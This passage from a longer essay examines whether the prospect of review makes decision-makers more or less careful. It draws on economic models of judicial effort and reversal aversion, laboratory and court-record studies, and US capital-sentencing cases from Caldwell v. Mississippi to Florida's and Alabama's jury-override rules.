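In the same study, judges facing a like-minded appeal court published more opinions, and the appeal court upheld them more often, although the opinions were not as good. A judge's record on appeal can therefore improve without her work improving, because her reviewers are predictable.

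### Pleasing the reviewer

The main objection to the view that review strengthens care is that people who want to avoid reversal may try to find out what the reviewer will accept, which is not always what is right.

*Do the Right Thing* describes how making managers in advertising agencies accountable could encourage them to emphasise whatever the people they answered to found acceptable, rather than rely on the most accurate information. Within the same company, research staff who expected to justify their decisions to supervisors who liked numbers were likely to favour a quantitative style, while creative staff, whose supervisors valued empathy and personal judgment, were likely to favour those instead.

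Appeal judges also differ among themselves. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) found that since 2000, all-Democratic panels have reversed trial judges nominated by Republican presidents about 9 percentage points more often than all-Republican panels have, against a baseline of 39%. *Is Justice Really Blind?* (Sen, 2015) found that appeal courts overturn Black federal trial judges more often than white ones, by up to 10 percentage points, and that the gap persists after controlling for experience, education, professional ratings and the make-up of the panel. Neither study shows which of the reversed decisions were wrong. But if the chance of reversal depends on who reviews the case and who decided it, a judge who tries to minimise reversals is aiming at something other than accuracy.

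In a formal model by Hubert, a judge who strongly dislikes reversal can end up favouring the litigant with more resources, even if she has no bias of her own. A wealthy company can afford to appeal a ruling against it, but a tenant without a lawyer probably can't, so the judge is less likely to be reversed if she favours the company.

Fear of reversal can also make judges defensive. Lebovits (2023) argues that the threat of reversal makes trial judges usefully cautious, but that too much fear leads them to "commit to few conclusions". They may privately think that one side should win easily and still write as if the case were close, so that a higher court has less to attack. A defensive opinion can take at least as long to write as a careful one, so measuring only the judge's hours would count that time as care, even though none of it went into getting the decision right.

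The prospect of review can even lead a judge away from the correct decision. In a variation on the builder's case, neither the litigants nor the judge can tell whether the appeal court would award $100,000 or $200,000, and the two are equally likely. The judge correctly thinks the award should be $100,000. But the builder would expect $150,000 from an appeal that costs him $10,000, so he will appeal any award below $140,000. To prevent the appeal, she awards $140,000, which is $40,000 too high. Shavell accepts that uncertainty about appeals can have this effect, and that review may then do more harm than good.

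He also shows that the harm disappears if appeal judges have different leanings but are right on average, and nobody can predict which of them will hear the case. The trial judge then does best to behave as if the appeal court were always right, because the panels' opposite leanings offset each other and she can't tailor her decision to any one panel. If she knows which panel she will face, the threat of reversal pushes her towards that panel's biases.

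A decision-maker who wants to avoid reversal will try to get the decision right when being right is the easiest way to survive the review. A nurse who calculates a drug dose knows that a colleague will recalculate it from the same prescription. The colleague will object to a dose that is too high as readily as one that is too low, and won't accept a well-written explanation in place of the right number, so the nurse can satisfy the colleague only by getting the dose right. A judge choosing a prison sentence has no such number to aim at, so her best guide to avoiding reversal may be what the higher court has accepted before.

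## The view that the terms of the review decide

On the third view, the effect of later review on care depends on how likely the review is to catch a mistake and on the consequences of being caught. The same person may therefore relax under one review and work harder under another. The nurse calculating a dose and the judge choosing a sentence both respond to the prospect of review, but only the nurse has to be right to pass it. Lerner and Tetlock's list of conditions is a psychological version of this view, and the economists' version can be written in one line of algebra.

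### What a mistake costs the person who makes it

The following model is only an illustration. A judge puts effort $e$ into a case and decides it correctly with probability $p(e)$. If she is wrong, a review catches the error with probability $q$, and she suffers a cost $R$ from being reversed. If the review misses the error, it stands, and that costs her $L$ because she cares about the people in the case. Her expected cost is

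$$(1-p(e))\,[qR+(1-q)L].$$

The bracket is what a mistake costs her on average, so it is also her stake in being right. It equals

$$L+q(R-L).$$

Without review, her stake is $L$. As with the junior doctor, review raises her stake only if she minds being reversed more than she minds a mistake that stands ($R$ greater than $L$). The chance of being caught affects only how much her stake changes.

Suppose the first decision-maker would give up ten hours of her own time to stop a mistake from standing, so $L=10$, and the review catches half of her mistakes. Her stake falls to $10+0.5(4-10)=7$ if being reversed bothers her as much as losing four hours, and rises to 13 if it bothers her as much as losing sixteen.

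Suppose that reading the whole file takes three hours and cuts her chance of error from 50% to 10%. With a stake of 10, reading saves her an expected four hours' worth of regret, so she reads. With a stake of 7, it saves only 2.8 hours' worth, so she skims. The table shows what happens as the review gets better at catching errors.

| Chance that review catches an error | Stake if reversal costs 4 | Errors left per 100 cases | Stake if reversal costs 16 | Errors left per 100 cases |
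|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 9 | 10.6 | 9 |
| 50% | 7 | 25 | 13 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 5 | 15.4 | 1 |

When the judge doesn't much mind being reversed, a review that catches half of her errors leaves more than twice as many uncorrected as no review would, because she skims the file when she can rely on the review. A review that catches only 10% is too weak for her to rely on, so she still reads the file. One that catches 90% corrects enough errors to make up for her skimming.

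In the junior doctor's version of the model, patients were never worse off, because she could reduce her care a few seconds at a time. The judge has an all-or-nothing choice, so a modest fall in her stake is enough to change it. Most real work probably falls between these cases, since someone who decides to open a file can still read it more or less closely.

The model also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they instead overturn one in five, the judge who hates reversal suffers both a reversal and a wrong result in those cases, an average loss of $0.2\times(16+10)=5.2$ hours per correct decision. Her stake in being right drops from 13 to 7.8 hours, so even she has less reason to be careful than she would without any review.

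### When the reviewer depends on the first decision-maker

Careful work would be a better defence against bad reviewers if it also made them less likely to err. *Judicial effort and the appeal system* (Feess and Sarel, 2015) models this possibility. It compares the trial judge to someone who texts a lunch order for two colleagues on a phone with autocorrect. The phone fixes most typing mistakes but occasionally ruins a correct word, and each time it changes something it makes a noise loud enough for the boss to hear. Whether the sender types more carefully depends partly on whether careful typing makes the autocorrect less likely to err.

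In most earlier models, the appeal court's accuracy was fixed. In Feess and Sarel's model, it rises with the trial judge's effort. For instance, a judge who questions witnesses thoroughly and records their answers leaves the appeal court with better evidence. If a little extra effort improves the appeal court's accuracy at least as much as the judge's own, every judge works harder when litigants can appeal, regardless of how much she minds being reversed. Otherwise, the only judges who work harder are those who mind reversal enough relative to how much they mind errors.

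An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose that litigants appeal half of all decisions, and that an extra hour of work per case raises the trial judge's accuracy from 80% to 84%. Without appeals, the hour raises final accuracy by four percentage points. With appeals, if the appeal court is right 90% of the time regardless of the trial judge's work, the hour raises final accuracy from 85% to 87%, which is half the gain without appeals. But if the hour also raises the appeal court's accuracy from 90% to 95%, final accuracy rises from 85% to 89.5%, which is slightly more than the gain without appeals.

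Her wish not to be reversed also gives her a reason to put in the extra hour. When she does, the share of appeals that end in reversal falls from 26% to about 23% if the appeal court's accuracy stays at 90%, or to about 19% if it rises to 95%.

Feess and Sarel think this condition distinguishes common-law from civil-law systems. They say appeal courts in common-law countries such as the United States rely on the facts that trial courts gathered, while those in civil-law countries, including much of continental Europe, reconsider the whole case. They therefore expect less effort from civil-law trial judges, and advise those systems to make sure that judges care about being reversed.

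The same reasoning applies outside the courts. A reviewer benefits a good deal from the first person's care when working from that person's notes, but not at all when starting again from the raw material. This counts against fresh review, at least in terms of effort, and shows that two reviews with the same catch rate can affect the person being reviewed differently. But a complete record has a drawback for a judge who cares only about her reputation, because it helps the appeal court find her mistakes as well as confirm her correct decisions. She might try to get the case right while writing down as little as possible.

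### Fear of reversal without extra work

Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, give the trial judge the same stake as in the illustration above. They extend a model of Shavell's in which judges care only about avoiding reversal and so always work harder when litigants can appeal. If judges also care about avoiding errors, those who care more about errors than about reversal may work less when litigants can appeal.

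This does not recommend appointing judges who don't care about the outcome, even in the simple model, though Feess and Sarel point out that it could seem to. Suppose review catches half of all errors and the reversal cost is 4. A judge who minds errors at 10 then has a stake of 7 under review, and a judge who minds them at 2 has a stake of 3. Review makes the first judge less careful and the second more careful, but the first still has more than twice as much reason to get the case right.

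Feess and Sarel object mainly that Chopard and colleagues treat the appeal court's accuracy as fixed. They also question the assumption that litigants appeal only wrong decisions. If losers also appeal correct ones, the appeal court will sometimes overturn them by mistake, which gives a judge who cares about the result a reason to do work that protects a correct decision. A 2013 model by Robin Christmann reaches the opposite conclusion from Chopard and colleagues, with judges who care about results working harder under appeal and judges who care about reputation working less. Feess and Sarel show that both conclusions are special cases of their own model, and that the disagreement comes from different assumptions about appeals.

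*Appeals Process, Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2014), an earlier version by Chopard and colleagues, finds that even a judge who minds reversal more than error may work less once an appeal is possible. In this version, the only possible mistake is to acquit a guilty defendant, and the appeal court corrects some of those acquittals. This deters some crime, so the judge has fewer chances to make the mistake. Suppose $L$ is 10, $R$ is 12 and the appeal court corrects half of her errors. Her stake in a case with a guilty defendant then rises from 10 to 11. But if the appeal court also deters enough crime to cut the share of guilty defendants from 50% to 40%, her average stake per case falls from 5 to 4.4.

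This argument makes the questionable assumption that if appeals deter crime, a larger share of the people on trial will be innocent. Deterrence should lead to fewer arrests and trials, but it may not change that share, and a judge with fewer trials would have more time for each. Even if the share did change, innocent defendants also need a careful judge. When Chopard and colleagues add wrongful convictions to the model, the effect of appeals on the judge's effort depends partly on which kind of error her work does more to prevent. They find that appeals can still reduce effort, whether or not prosecutors can appeal an acquittal (in the United States, they can't).

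Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, finds the same dividing line with a different model. The losing litigant doesn't know whether the judge made a mistake and has to decide how hard to look for one. The appeal court usually upholds the ruling unless he finds a mistake. Provided that the judge learns something reliable about the case from her work, she works harder than she would without appeals if she cares more about avoiding a reversal than about reaching a correct outcome. If she cares less about avoiding a reversal, she works less hard and relies on the loser to find her errors.

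But a judge who fears reversal can favour the richer litigant instead of working harder, as with the wealthy company and the tenant. Suppose the defendant is richer, the judge's inquiries have turned up nothing new, and she thinks there is a 52% chance that the plaintiff should win. With the litigants' costs in Hübert's diagrams, she faces a 21% chance of reversal if she rules for the plaintiff and a 14% chance if she rules for the defendant. If she minds reversal six times as much as she values a correct outcome, she rules for the defendant, even though she thinks the plaintiff is slightly more likely to be right.

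Hübert shows that a judge who is free to lean toward the safer ruling never works harder than she would if she had to rule for the more likely winner, and in close cases she works less. A strong fear of reversal can therefore make her more diligent than she would be without appeals, but less diligent than the strength of the fear would suggest, because she responds to it partly by choosing the safer ruling.

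Some judges may even welcome an appeal. In *Careerist Judges*, Levy considers judges who want to be seen as good at interpreting the law. An appeal shows others whether the judge got the law right, and Levy finds that such judges contradict earlier decisions more often than they should. The simple model assumes that review can only hurt the judge, so it leaves out judges who expect to be upheld and hope that people will notice.

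### What the laboratory can test

Algebra can't show how people actually respond to these incentives, so Feess and Sarel's draft includes a plan for an experiment. Participants in the role of trial judges would choose how much effort to put into a case, knowing that the result would affect other participants. Some would face no appeal. For the others, a computer would act as the appeal court and reverse decisions with probabilities that everybody knew. The experiment would vary how much a participant's effort improved the appeal court's accuracy and how much a reversal cost. In one version reversals would cost nothing, which would separate the wish to be right from the wish not to be overruled.

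In the published article, *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (2018), Feess and Sarel report that the results broadly supported the model. Three factors had a positive effect on effort: the cost of being reversed, the link between effort and the appeal court's accuracy, and participants' concern for others, which Feess and Sarel measured in several ways.

This is the most direct evidence that the terms of an appeal can change how hard the first decision-maker works, because the experimenters changed those terms. It can't show whether appeals make real judges work harder. That depends on whether judges mind being reversed more than they mind an error that stands, and in an experiment the researchers set the penalty for reversal. Being reversed by a computer also isn't embarrassing in the way that being reversed by a senior colleague can be. Finally, choosing an effort level is different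 from staying alert through a long file. Someone could choose to work hard and still miss things, as the circuit-board inspectors seem to have done.

Student participants are less of a problem here than they may seem. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of the experimental work on judges, describes studies in which laboratory participants served the people they were deciding for, even though they had no stake of their own and had to give something up to do so. People newly given the role of judge can apparently care about getting it right, so the conflict between $R$ and $L$ also arises in the laboratory.

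A later laboratory study measures something different, though it sounds like a second test. In *Scrutinizing Punishment Institutions*, Lewisch, Ottone and Ponzano (2025) gave students at an Italian university 200 tokens each and let some of them take 50 from another player. A third player could pay 10 tokens to fine the thief. In one version of the game, a fourth player automatically reviewed that decision and could pay 10 tokens to replace it. If the decision was replaced, the third player lost 20 tokens.

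Without review, 9 of 42 third players (21.4%) chose to punish a theft, compared with 12 of 45 (26.7%) with review. The difference was not statistically significant in a simple comparison. A regression that adjusted for players' characteristics put the effect at 11 percentage points and just missed the usual threshold for significance ($p=0.052$). The reviewers had a much clearer effect, replacing nine decisions not to punish with a fine and raising the final punishment rate to 46.7%. That final rate is the strongest support for Lewisch and colleagues' prediction that review would lead to more punishment.

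The incentives may explain why the first players changed so little. The reviewers overruled nine of the 33 who didn't punish (27%), so the expected loss from letting a thief go was about 5.5 tokens, while punishing him cost 10. A player who cared only about money and guessed the reviewers' behaviour correctly would still have done nothing. At that rate of reversal, the penalty for being overruled would have to be above 36 tokens for punishing to pay.

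The game used by Lewisch and colleagues does not test care, because everyone in it knew whether a theft had taken place. They say that they left out fact-finding and effort spent on accuracy. The decision-maker in their game is closer to Shavell's judge, who knows the right award but would prefer another, than to a judge who has to study the file to find out what the right award is.

Lewisch and colleagues also varied whether the third player had to write down reasons. When nobody reviewed the decision, 31% of players who had to give reasons punished the thief. When a reviewer would read the reasons, 29.5% did, and reviewers confirmed 96% of decisions, compared with 80% when they saw no reasons. The researchers think that some players used their reasons to persuade the reviewer to let a decision not to punish stand. If so, requiring reasons, which was meant to make the first decision-maker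 think harder, weakened the review.

### Effort in a Hamburg court

Real judges are harder to study, partly because nobody can log their attention. Berlemann and Christmann (2016), in *Do judges react to the probability of appellate review?*, used case records from a civil court in Hamburg and concluded that its judges made less effort when an appeal was unlikely. According to their 2014 working paper of the same name, the court completed 2,360 cases in 2009, of which 580 ended in a decision by a single judge. Litigants could appeal 377 of those decisions and appealed 139.

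Berlemann and Christmann first estimated the probability of appeal for every case, using only four facts that the judge could see beforehand and had not chosen. Litigants appealed more often when the defendant had a lawyer and when the parties and the judge had exchanged more pages of correspondence. They appealed less often in traffic cases and when the judge was a woman.

They then compared this probability with seven signs of effort. To account for the difficulty of the case, they adjusted for the length of the judge's summary of the facts, except where that length was itself the sign of effort. When an appeal was 20 percentage points more likely, the judges' legal reasoning was about 146 words longer, compared with an average of 819. The judges also cited about 0.6 more precedents and one more legal provision, and took about a month and a half longer. The judges did not cite significantly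 more academic literature, and their formal orders were no longer.

In the simple model, a judge's effort rises with the chance of being caught only if the judge minds reversal more than an uncorrected error. That is plausible for this court, because half of the disputes were worth less than €2,000, and a judge with hundreds of small claims may not worry much about any one of them.

The low risk of reversal is harder to reconcile with this reading. Fewer than one appeal in ten succeeded, so the higher court reversed fewer than 14 of the 377 decisions. Reversals may have been rare because the judges took care over the risky cases, or judges may dislike an appeal even when they expect the higher court to uphold their decision.

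The judges may also have given no thought to appeals. A defendant's lawyer raises legal points that the judge has to answer, which takes more words and citations. Long correspondence also takes more time to exchange and read. The features that predict an appeal can therefore lengthen a judgment directly. The summary of the facts is a poor guide to this kind of difficulty, since a dispute with simple facts can raise an awkward question of law. Berlemann and Christmann got similar results when they also adjusted for the field of law, but that adjustment doesn't account for the lawyers or the correspondence.

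Their measures also have problems. A case can sit untouched for months, so its duration may reflect the parties' delays more than the judge's work. A longer statement of reasons may be the defensive writing that Lebovits describes. The records don't show whether the longer judgments were more often right.

Even if all these measures were perfect, the comparison would show only how the judges divided their effort between cases. The working paper says judges work harder when an appeal is likely, and the published article says they work less when it is unlikely. Both descriptions fit the same sloping line, which can't show how hard the judges would have worked if no one could have appealed. The judges may have had a fixed number of hours and moved some from quiet litigants to combative ones. Berlemann and Christmann call that inefficient, because a case can need careful thought even if neither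 side is likely to appeal.

The court's records contained 203 decisions that nobody could appeal, but Berlemann and Christmann left them out of their estimates. Those decisions would have made an imperfect comparison, because cases without a right of appeal may differ in other ways. Following the same courts before and after a right of appeal was introduced would be more informative. Feess and Sarel call a test on actual judges "mission impossible", partly because there is no group of judges who face no appeals. That may be too pessimistic, because France had no appeal against verdicts in its courts for the most serious crimes until 2001, when it gave one to both defendants and prosecutors. Chopard and colleagues mention the reform but don't examine its effect on the courts' work. A researcher who did would still need a good measure of effort.

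### Who does the work again

One drawback of being reversed is extra work. An appeal court can remand a case, which means sending it back to the lower court to decide again, so a judge who dislikes repeating work has a reason to get it right the first time. This incentive is weaker if she can pass the repeat work to someone else.

When the US Supreme Court remands a case to a federal appeal court, the appeal judges can decide it again or remand it to the trial court. Sarel and Demirtas (2017), in *Delegation at the U.S. federal appellate courts*, examined about 12,500 appeal cases and found that judges were almost twice as likely to send a case down to the trial court if it had come to them on remand from the Supreme Court. A later version, *Delegation in a multi-tier court system*, published in a journal in 2021, reports the same pattern.

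Sarel and Demirtas suspect that some appeal judges are avoiding work. But their data record what the judges did with each case, with no direct measure of effort, and judges can have legitimate reasons to send a case down to a trial court. The cases that the Supreme Court takes are unusual. If it announces a new legal test, applying that test may require facts that the old one did not, and trial courts are better equipped to establish them. Appeal judges may also prefer not to set a precedent in an especially difficult case.

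Sarel and Demirtas tried to rule out such explanations by adjusting for features of the cases and analysing the text of a random sample of decisions. They also looked at politics, assuming that a case's complexity is unrelated to how far apart the judges' views are. An appeal court that wants to save work should still hesitate to remand a case to a trial judge likely to decide it in a way the court dislikes. They found that the gap between cases from the Supreme Court and other cases did vary with the political distances between the courts, but not consistently. A greater distance between the appeal court and the trial court sometimes made a remand less likely, but in other combinations it had no effect or the opposite one.

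This makes it less likely that the needs of the case explain everything. It is weaker evidence that judges are shirking, since those who send cases to like-minded colleagues may care more about the result than about their own workload.

The threat of a remand gives appeal judges less reason to be careful in the first place if they do hand the extra work down to trial judges. Sarel and Demirtas's data show how the extra work from a mistake can fall on someone who didn't make it, because the trial judge who has to take the case again may have decided it correctly the first time. The data don't show whether the appeal judges were less careful.

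## What courts have held about telling a jury of later review

In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court limited how far a state may encourage a capital jury to hope that a higher court will correct its mistakes. Lawyers have argued ever since about where that limit lies.

A US death penalty trial has two stages. The jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty of a crime that can carry a death sentence. If it convicts, a second hearing determines the sentence. The prosecution tries to prove aggravating circumstances, facts that the law treats as making a murder worse, such as a robbery or a record of violence. The defence offers mitigating evidence, or reasons for mercy, such as the defendant's youth. Caldwell's jurors could choose death only if they found at least one aggravating circumstance and thought the aggravating circumstances outweighed the mitigating ones.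 If they couldn't agree within a reasonable time, the judge had to impose life imprisonment, so a single juror who held out could prevent a death sentence.

No rule sets how much weight a man's youth should have against four earlier convictions for violent crimes, the number Caldwell had. Jurors make a moral judgment with little guidance. The Court had allowed them that freedom partly because it assumed they would feel the seriousness of the decision.

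### What Caldwell's jurors heard

Caldwell's defence lawyers reminded the jurors that death is final and twice called the choice "an awesome responsibility". When the prosecutor answered that the jury's decision was not final, the defence objected, but the trial judge told him to make his point in full so that the jurors wouldn't be confused. The prosecutor then complained that the defence was making it sound as if someone would hang Caldwell in front of the courthouse within moments. He told the jurors that the state's supreme court would review their decision automatically, and repeated the word "automatically".

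The prosecutor told the jurors that their decision was not final, but he also told them that it was theirs to make. The majority left these further remarks out of its account, and the dissent quoted them at length. The prosecutor compared the law to the rules of a football game and said that deciding the facts was the jurors' job and nobody else's. He said the legislature had wanted the people rather than the court to determine whether the case for death outweighed the case against it. He objected only to the defence portraying the jurors as a hangman in a black mask.

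The prosecutor had told Caldwell's jurors that their decision would be reviewed, but that review was narrow. Mississippi's supreme court would overturn a death verdict if it went against the overwhelming weight of the evidence, or if the evidence of aggravating circumstances was too weak for a jury to consider. The court did not consider whether the defendant deserved mercy. When Caldwell appealed, the judges unanimously upheld his conviction but split four to four on whether to overturn the sentence, and the tie left it in place.

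In Caldwell v. Mississippi (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated a death sentence by five votes to three. The Court reads the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, as requiring special reliability in death sentences. The majority held that a death sentence does not meet this requirement if the state has led the jurors to believe that someone else is responsible for deciding whether death is appropriate.

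### Four reasons to distrust the remark

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, began with the limits of appeal courts. Appeal judges work from a written record, have not watched witnesses such as the defendant's mother testify, and presume that the jury was right. If jurors leave it to these judges to decide whether the defendant should die, nobody answers that moral question. This is Marshall's strongest reason because it depends least on guesses about jurors' minds. It also fits Feess and Sarel's point about reviewers who rely on the first decision-maker's work, since appeal judges can't easily tell whether a jury thought carefully before imposing a death sentence.

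He took another argument from Justice John Paul Stevens, who had raised it in an earlier case. Jurors who don't think a defendant should die may still want to condemn what he did as strongly as they can. If they believe a court will correct the sentence, they can vote for death to express that condemnation. If they expect the court to overturn nine in ten excessive death sentences, but it overturns only one in ten, they think they are accepting a 10% risk of an execution they don't want when the risk is actually 90%.

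Marshall also saw that one-way review lets jurors pass their responsibility to a higher court only by choosing death. He thought they were more likely to notice this because the prosecutor had mentioned review only of a death sentence. He did not consider reversal aversion, which would push jurors towards a life sentence. It is probably rare among jurors, though, because they serve once and have no promotion to lose. A reversal therefore probably bothers a juror less than a mistaken death sentence would. If so, the economists' models predict that review makes her less careful.

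Finally, Marshall thought jurors would want to believe the prosecutor because they are new to the work, the choice is painful, and the judges who would review it are the most senior in the state. In a divided jury, those who favour death could use the promise of review to persuade the others. One holdout was enough to save Caldwell's life, so if the jury had split eleven to one for death, the prosecutor's remark would have had to sway only one juror.

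Most of this concerns which way jurors vote, and little concerns how hard they think. A jury could deliberate for days, re-examine every exhibit, and still choose death to send a message. The majority clearly worried that jurors would feel less responsible, but it did not claim that jurors who expect an appeal listen less closely to witnesses.

Mississippi argued that an ordinary standard of fairness should apply. In *Donnelly v. DeChristoforo* (1974), the Court had let a conviction stand after a prosecutor speculated about what the defendant hoped for, partly because the trial judge had told the jurors to ignore it. The trial judge in *Caldwell*, however, had endorsed the prosecutor's remark about later review. Marshall added that the American Bar Association and nearly every state supreme court to consider this kind of argument since 1972 had condemned it. Mississippi's own supreme court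 had begun to throw out death sentences because of it. This consensus among lawyers suggests that many people with trial experience thought the argument worked, though it is not data about jurors.

### Whether the fault lay in misleading the jury

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor supplied the fifth vote for a narrower reason. She declined to join the part of Marshall's opinion that called the existence of an appeal irrelevant to whether a person should die. In her view, the prosecutor was wrong to give a false picture of the review. Laypeople can't be expected to know how limited it is, and the word "automatic" makes it sound thorough. She saw nothing in the Constitution to stop a state from giving jurors an accurate account of the appeal if it thinks they would decide more reliably with one.

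The difference matters for the design of any review. Suppose the trial judge had told the jurors that a higher court would review a death sentence, but would presume they were right, could not show mercy, and would not reconsider whether Caldwell deserved to die. They would probably have felt more responsible than if nobody had mentioned an appeal, because some jurors arrive with an exaggerated idea of what appeal courts do, and saying nothing would not correct it.

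Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the majority had merely assumed that a few sentences made the jurors feel less responsible, and that jurors who feel less responsible are more likely to choose death. He doubted the first assumption because the jurors had also heard a plea for mercy from Caldwell and his mother, instructions from the judge, and the rest of the prosecutor's speech. He took the speech to mean that the jury was not *solely* responsible, which was true. Rehnquist said he might well have agreed that the trial was unfair if the prosecutor had told the jurors to impose death because the appeals court would fix any mistake, and the judge had not corrected the remark.

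Rehnquist was right that the majority had no evidence of an effect, but his confidence that the jurors understood their importance was also a guess. He noted that nothing in the record showed that they had relied on anything except the evidence, but a jury that gives no reasons was unlikely to leave such a sign. The two sides disagreed about who should lose when nobody can know whether the remark mattered. The majority vacated the sentence because it could not say that the remark had no effect, while Rehnquist would have let the sentence stand despite that uncertainty.

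### From responsibility to accuracy

The Mississippi judges who upheld the sentence had relied on *California v. Ramos* (1983). California required trial judges to tell capital juries that the governor could shorten a sentence of life without parole. That could frighten a juror into choosing death, but the Supreme Court, in an opinion by O'Connor, allowed the instruction because it was true and bore on whether the defendant might one day be free and dangerous. Ramos also complained that the jurors were never told the governor could commute a death sentence. The Court replied that telling them might make them take the choice less seriously, and it decided *Caldwell* on much the same concern two years later.

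After *Caldwell*, O'Connor's emphasis on accuracy gradually prevailed. In *Dugger v. Adams* (1989), a Florida judge had told prospective jurors that they were only advising him and that the decision would be on his conscience, not theirs. Adams argued that this was misleading, because Florida law let a judge override a jury's recommendation of life only if virtually no reasonable person could disagree that death was right. The Court refused, five to four, to consider his claim because his lawyers had raised it too late, and Florida executed him that May. Justice Byron White added in the majority opinion that a defendant who relies on *Caldwell* must show that the remarks misdescribed the role that local law gave the jury.

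*Sawyer v. Smith* (1990) limited who could use the *Caldwell* rule. A Louisiana prosecutor had assured Sawyer's jurors that others would later decide whether they were wrong. Sawyer's ordinary appeals had ended in 1984, a year before *Caldwell*, and the Court held by five to four that *Caldwell* had created a new rule, which he could not invoke in a later federal challenge. Whether such a remark undid a sentence could therefore depend on when the defendant's ordinary appeals had ended.

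In *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994), the jurors learned during the sentencing hearing that another jury had already sentenced the defendant to death for a different murder. They might well have concluded that their vote made little difference, since the state was going to execute him anyway. A state appeal court later overturned the other conviction. The Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that *Caldwell* covers only statements that mislead jurors about their role in sentencing, and that this evidence had not misled them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the evidence created the same risk of jurors taking their task too lightly. O'Connor, concurring, accepted that an accurate description of the jury's role would be constitutional even if it lessened the jury's sense of responsibility.

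It is lawful to tell jurors truthfully that the judge will make the final decision, but unlawful to exaggerate how closely a deferential appeals court will review theirs. This distinction is odd if the concern is how carefully jurors decide, because the truthful statement should relieve them of far more responsibility. It makes more sense as a rule about honesty. A state may give the final decision to someone other than the jury, but if it gives the jury that decision, it may not mislead jurors about who is responsible for it.

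### Juries that only advised

Adams's trial took place in a judge-override state, where the trial judge could replace the jury's recommendation of life or death. Unlike the appellate court in Caldwell's case, the judge had seen the witnesses and could change the sentence in either direction. Jurors could therefore leave the choice to him without voting for death.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Wang, Danforth-Scott and colleagues (2026) ask the Supreme Court to hear the case of Michael Jackson, a Florida prisoner, and trace how Florida's death-sentencing system changed. They are his lawyers and argue for his side, but the statutes and rulings are a matter of record. Under a 1972 law, Florida juries gave an "advisory" opinion, and the judge had to make the findings that a death sentence required. The Supreme Court approved the system in *Spaziano v. Florida* (1984). In *Hurst v. Florida*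 (2016) it overruled that decision in part, holding that the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial requires a jury, not a judge, to find the aggravating circumstance that makes a death sentence possible.

Florida had argued that Hurst's jury must have found an aggravating circumstance, since it recommended death, but the Court refused to treat an advisory recommendation as a finding. That gave prisoners with older death sentences a new argument. Florida's supreme court had been upholding many of those sentences when the jury had unanimously recommended death, reasoning that such a jury would certainly have made the necessary finding if asked. The prisoners answered that those jurors had repeatedly heard that their verdict was only advice. They argued that under *Caldwell* the state could not now count the recommendation as if the jurors had believed that a man's life depended on it.

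The Supreme Court declined to hear these cases. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, dissented in *Truehill v. Florida* (2017) because the Florida court had not addressed the argument. The Florida court addressed it the next year in *Reynolds v. State*, concluding that the jurors had been told their role accurately under the law of the time. Sotomayor dissented again when the Supreme Court declined to hear Reynolds's case in November 2018. Breyer wrote separately that this was one of more than eighty such cases. He thought the cases raised serious doubts about the sentences but preferred to reconsider the death penalty as a whole. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in support of the refusal.

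The Florida court's reply follows from *Romano*, but it doesn't fully answer the prisoners' argument. Even if an instruction is accurate when the judge gives it, it can make the jurors' answer poor evidence of what they would have done if the decision had been theirs. A friend who advises you to buy a house may be more hesitant about signing the mortgage herself. How much more hesitant the jurors would have been is a factual question that researchers had interviewed jurors about, and a court can't answer it from the wording of the instruction.

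Florida's supreme court held in 2016 that jurors had to agree unanimously on death, and the legislature wrote that into law in 2017. After new judges joined the court, it decided in *State v. Poole* (2020) that the Constitution requires unanimity only on the aggravating circumstance. A 2023 law then let a judge impose death if eight of the twelve jurors vote for it. The judge can still impose a life sentence after such a vote but can't impose death without it, so jurors who want to leave the decision to the judge can again do so only by voting for death.

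The 2023 law also removes a single juror's power to block a death sentence, which was central to Marshall's fear about divided juries. Eight jurors can now outvote four reluctant ones, so nobody needs to tell the four that a higher court will check the decision. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if exactly seven of the other eleven favour death, and she may take less care over a vote that probably won't matter. Wang and colleagues argue that a jury can properly express the community's conscience on life and death only if it has to deliberate until everyone agrees. They say about a third of new US death sentences now come from divided juries in Florida and Alabama, which requires at least ten votes for death. Florida's supreme court ruled against Jackson in December 2025, and his lawyers took the question to the U.S. Supreme Court in July 2026.

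Jackson's first jury, whose verdict was advisory, voted eight to four for death. After *Hurst* he received a new sentencing hearing, and a second jury, whose vote the judge needed to impose death, also split eight to four. Because the jurors and the hearings were different, the matching votes provide almost no evidence about the effect of calling a verdict advisory.

### The sentences Alabama left in place

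Alabama gave its judges more freedom than Florida did. They had to consider the jury's recommendation but could give it whatever weight they liked, and the Supreme Court accepted this in *Harris v. Alabama* (1995). In 2017 Alabama became the last state to abolish override, though only for future cases. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal organisation in Montgomery, has counted 112 overrides since 1976, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Governor Ivey considers cancelling death sentences* (2026).

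Jeffery Lee killed two people in a pawnshop robbery in 1998. His jury voted seven to five for life without parole, but the judge sentenced him to death. Five votes for death would be far too few under the present law. Lee asked for another review of his sentence after the repeal, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2018, according to Davis Vanguard's *Jeffrey Lee Faces Execution after Judge Overrides Jury's Life Sentence* (2026).

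One of the seven jurors who had voted for life spoke anonymously to CNN before the execution. Giraldo (2026) reported in *A jury voted for Jeffery Lee to receive a life sentence* that the juror described learning of the override as devastating, and said they first realised then that "I had wasted my time serving on a jury". The juror seems to have treated the vote as more than advice. But this is one person's memory of a trial about 25 years earlier, and a juror who had cared less might not have agreed to talk.

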